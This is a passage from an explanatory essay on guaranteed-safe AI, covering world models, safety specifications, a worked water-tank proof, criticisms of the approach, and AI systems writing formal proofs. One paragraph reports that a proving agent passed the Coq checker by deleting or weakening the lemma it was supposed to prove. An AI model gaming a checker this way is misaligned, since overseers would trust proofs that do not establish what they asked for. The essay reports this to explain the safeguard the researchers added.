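*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proof for more capable systems through an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states the property the system must have. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

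Suppose an AI system decides when to drain a water tank, and the specification requires the level to stay below 200 cm. In the world model, water flows in at up to 3 cm a minute, an open drain removes 5 cm a minute, and a sensor measures the level once a minute to within 2 cm. A simple program overrides the AI and keeps the drain open whenever the sensor reads 190 cm or more.

If the reading is below 190 cm, the real level is below 192 cm, so it will still be below 195 cm at the next reading. If that reading is 190 cm or more, the drain opens and the level falls by at least 2 cm a minute. A tank that starts below 190 cm therefore never reaches 200 cm, whatever the AI decides. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's neural network.

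Critics object that "harm" has no agreed formal definition. The tank has an obvious limit, but a dose of morphine that relieves one patient may kill another, and an explanation of how a virus spreads may help a doctor or a terrorist. One reply is that developers can prove narrower properties, such as a maximum dose. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over several, when nobody is sure which is right. These replies are convincing for machines with a few measurable dangers but much less so for a general assistant, because a list of narrow properties leaves out the harms that nobody listed, and a distribution helps only if it includes a good specification.

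The world model may also be wrong. If a storm brings in 12 cm of water a minute, the level could rise from just under 192 cm to almost 204 cm between two readings. The proof would still be valid for the world model, but the real tank would overflow. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observations, memory or predictions can lead to unsafe decisions, and that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe.

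Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model should include every effect that matters to the specification, not the whole world, and should overestimate the danger where feasible. The tank's owner could assume an inflow of 7 cm a minute and install a drain that removes 8 cm a minute. The level would then stay below 199 cm, but the extra safety would require a bigger drain. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers another answer, proposing agents that learn a world model with a measurable error and detect when they depart from the specification.

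Both replies work best where people know the physics and can measure the error. An engineer, for example, can look up the heaviest rainfall on record and add a margin. A world model for a chatbot would have to predict what millions of people do after reading its answers, and nobody yet has a model of people accurate enough to support a useful proof.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing the proof was the largest part of the work on seL4, and AI systems have recently become much better at this task. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the human proofs of 4,257 lemmas (smaller theorems that support larger ones) from Iris, a library for proving facts about programs that do several things at once. Claude Opus 4.7 then proved every lemma, and Coq, a proof checker similar to Isabelle, confirmed the proofs.

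The model solved 79% of the lemmas on its first attempt. It took about 380 hours in total, with five minutes for the average lemma and 4.7 hours for the hardest. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and give no price per proof. Earlier AI systems had proved 12% to 48% of the theorems in their tests, which were mostly easier.

Opus may have seen the original proofs during training, but Kan and colleagues report that its own proofs differed from them except in trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had proved in Lean, another proof checker, although much of this material already existed in Coq.

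Results elsewhere are less complete. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests AI models on proofs about system software written in Rust. Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least 87% of the 460 tasks whose original proofs relied on extra lemmas, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini solved 20% of the whole benchmark. The cost of the best models was still a concern. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small model with seven billion weights proved about 52% of 660 important theorems on seL4.

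Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. This is a great advantage over an AI inspector that delivers only a verdict. But an agent can still cheat by changing the statement it is supposed to prove. Kan and colleagues found that an agent free to edit the file could pass the Coq proof checker by deleting or weakening the lemma, so they added a separate check that each lemma was still present and unchanged.

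Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and a messaging client. The prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Supervising the agents cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand. For most of the code, however, the proofs showed only that it would run without certain kinds of error. Comparison with known correct answers, tests with other programs and human review revealed other defects that the prover couldn't detect.

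These savings apply mainly to writing proofs. Kan and colleagues gave Opus the exact statement of every lemma, and choosing those statements is a large part of the work on a new system. In the first stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does, and the team had to work out which ones it needed before it could prove them. Philipp's results suggest that agents can also do some of the work of choosing what to prove, at least for simpler properties.

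People also still have to decide what the software should do. seL4's abstract specification took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof. If AI did most of the proving, the specification could become the largest part of the work. An AI could draft it, but a proof checker can't verify that the draft describes what the users need.

Proofs that take less work would help most after a change. If Philipp's saving in labor applied to seL4's reply permissions, the person-year of work would shrink to one to three weeks of supervision, which fits easily between two releases of a frontier model. AI may also let people prove what they previously had to assume. At MIT, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) are using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel, against a detailed description of the processor that includes interrupts and power failures.

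For an AI company, the most promising targets for proof are the ordinary programs around the neural network, such as those that isolate an agent or check its permissions. AI can also help verify networks. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to write a verification tool in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no recorded wrong answers. The tool still needs a precise property to prove, and splitting cases can take exponentially long.
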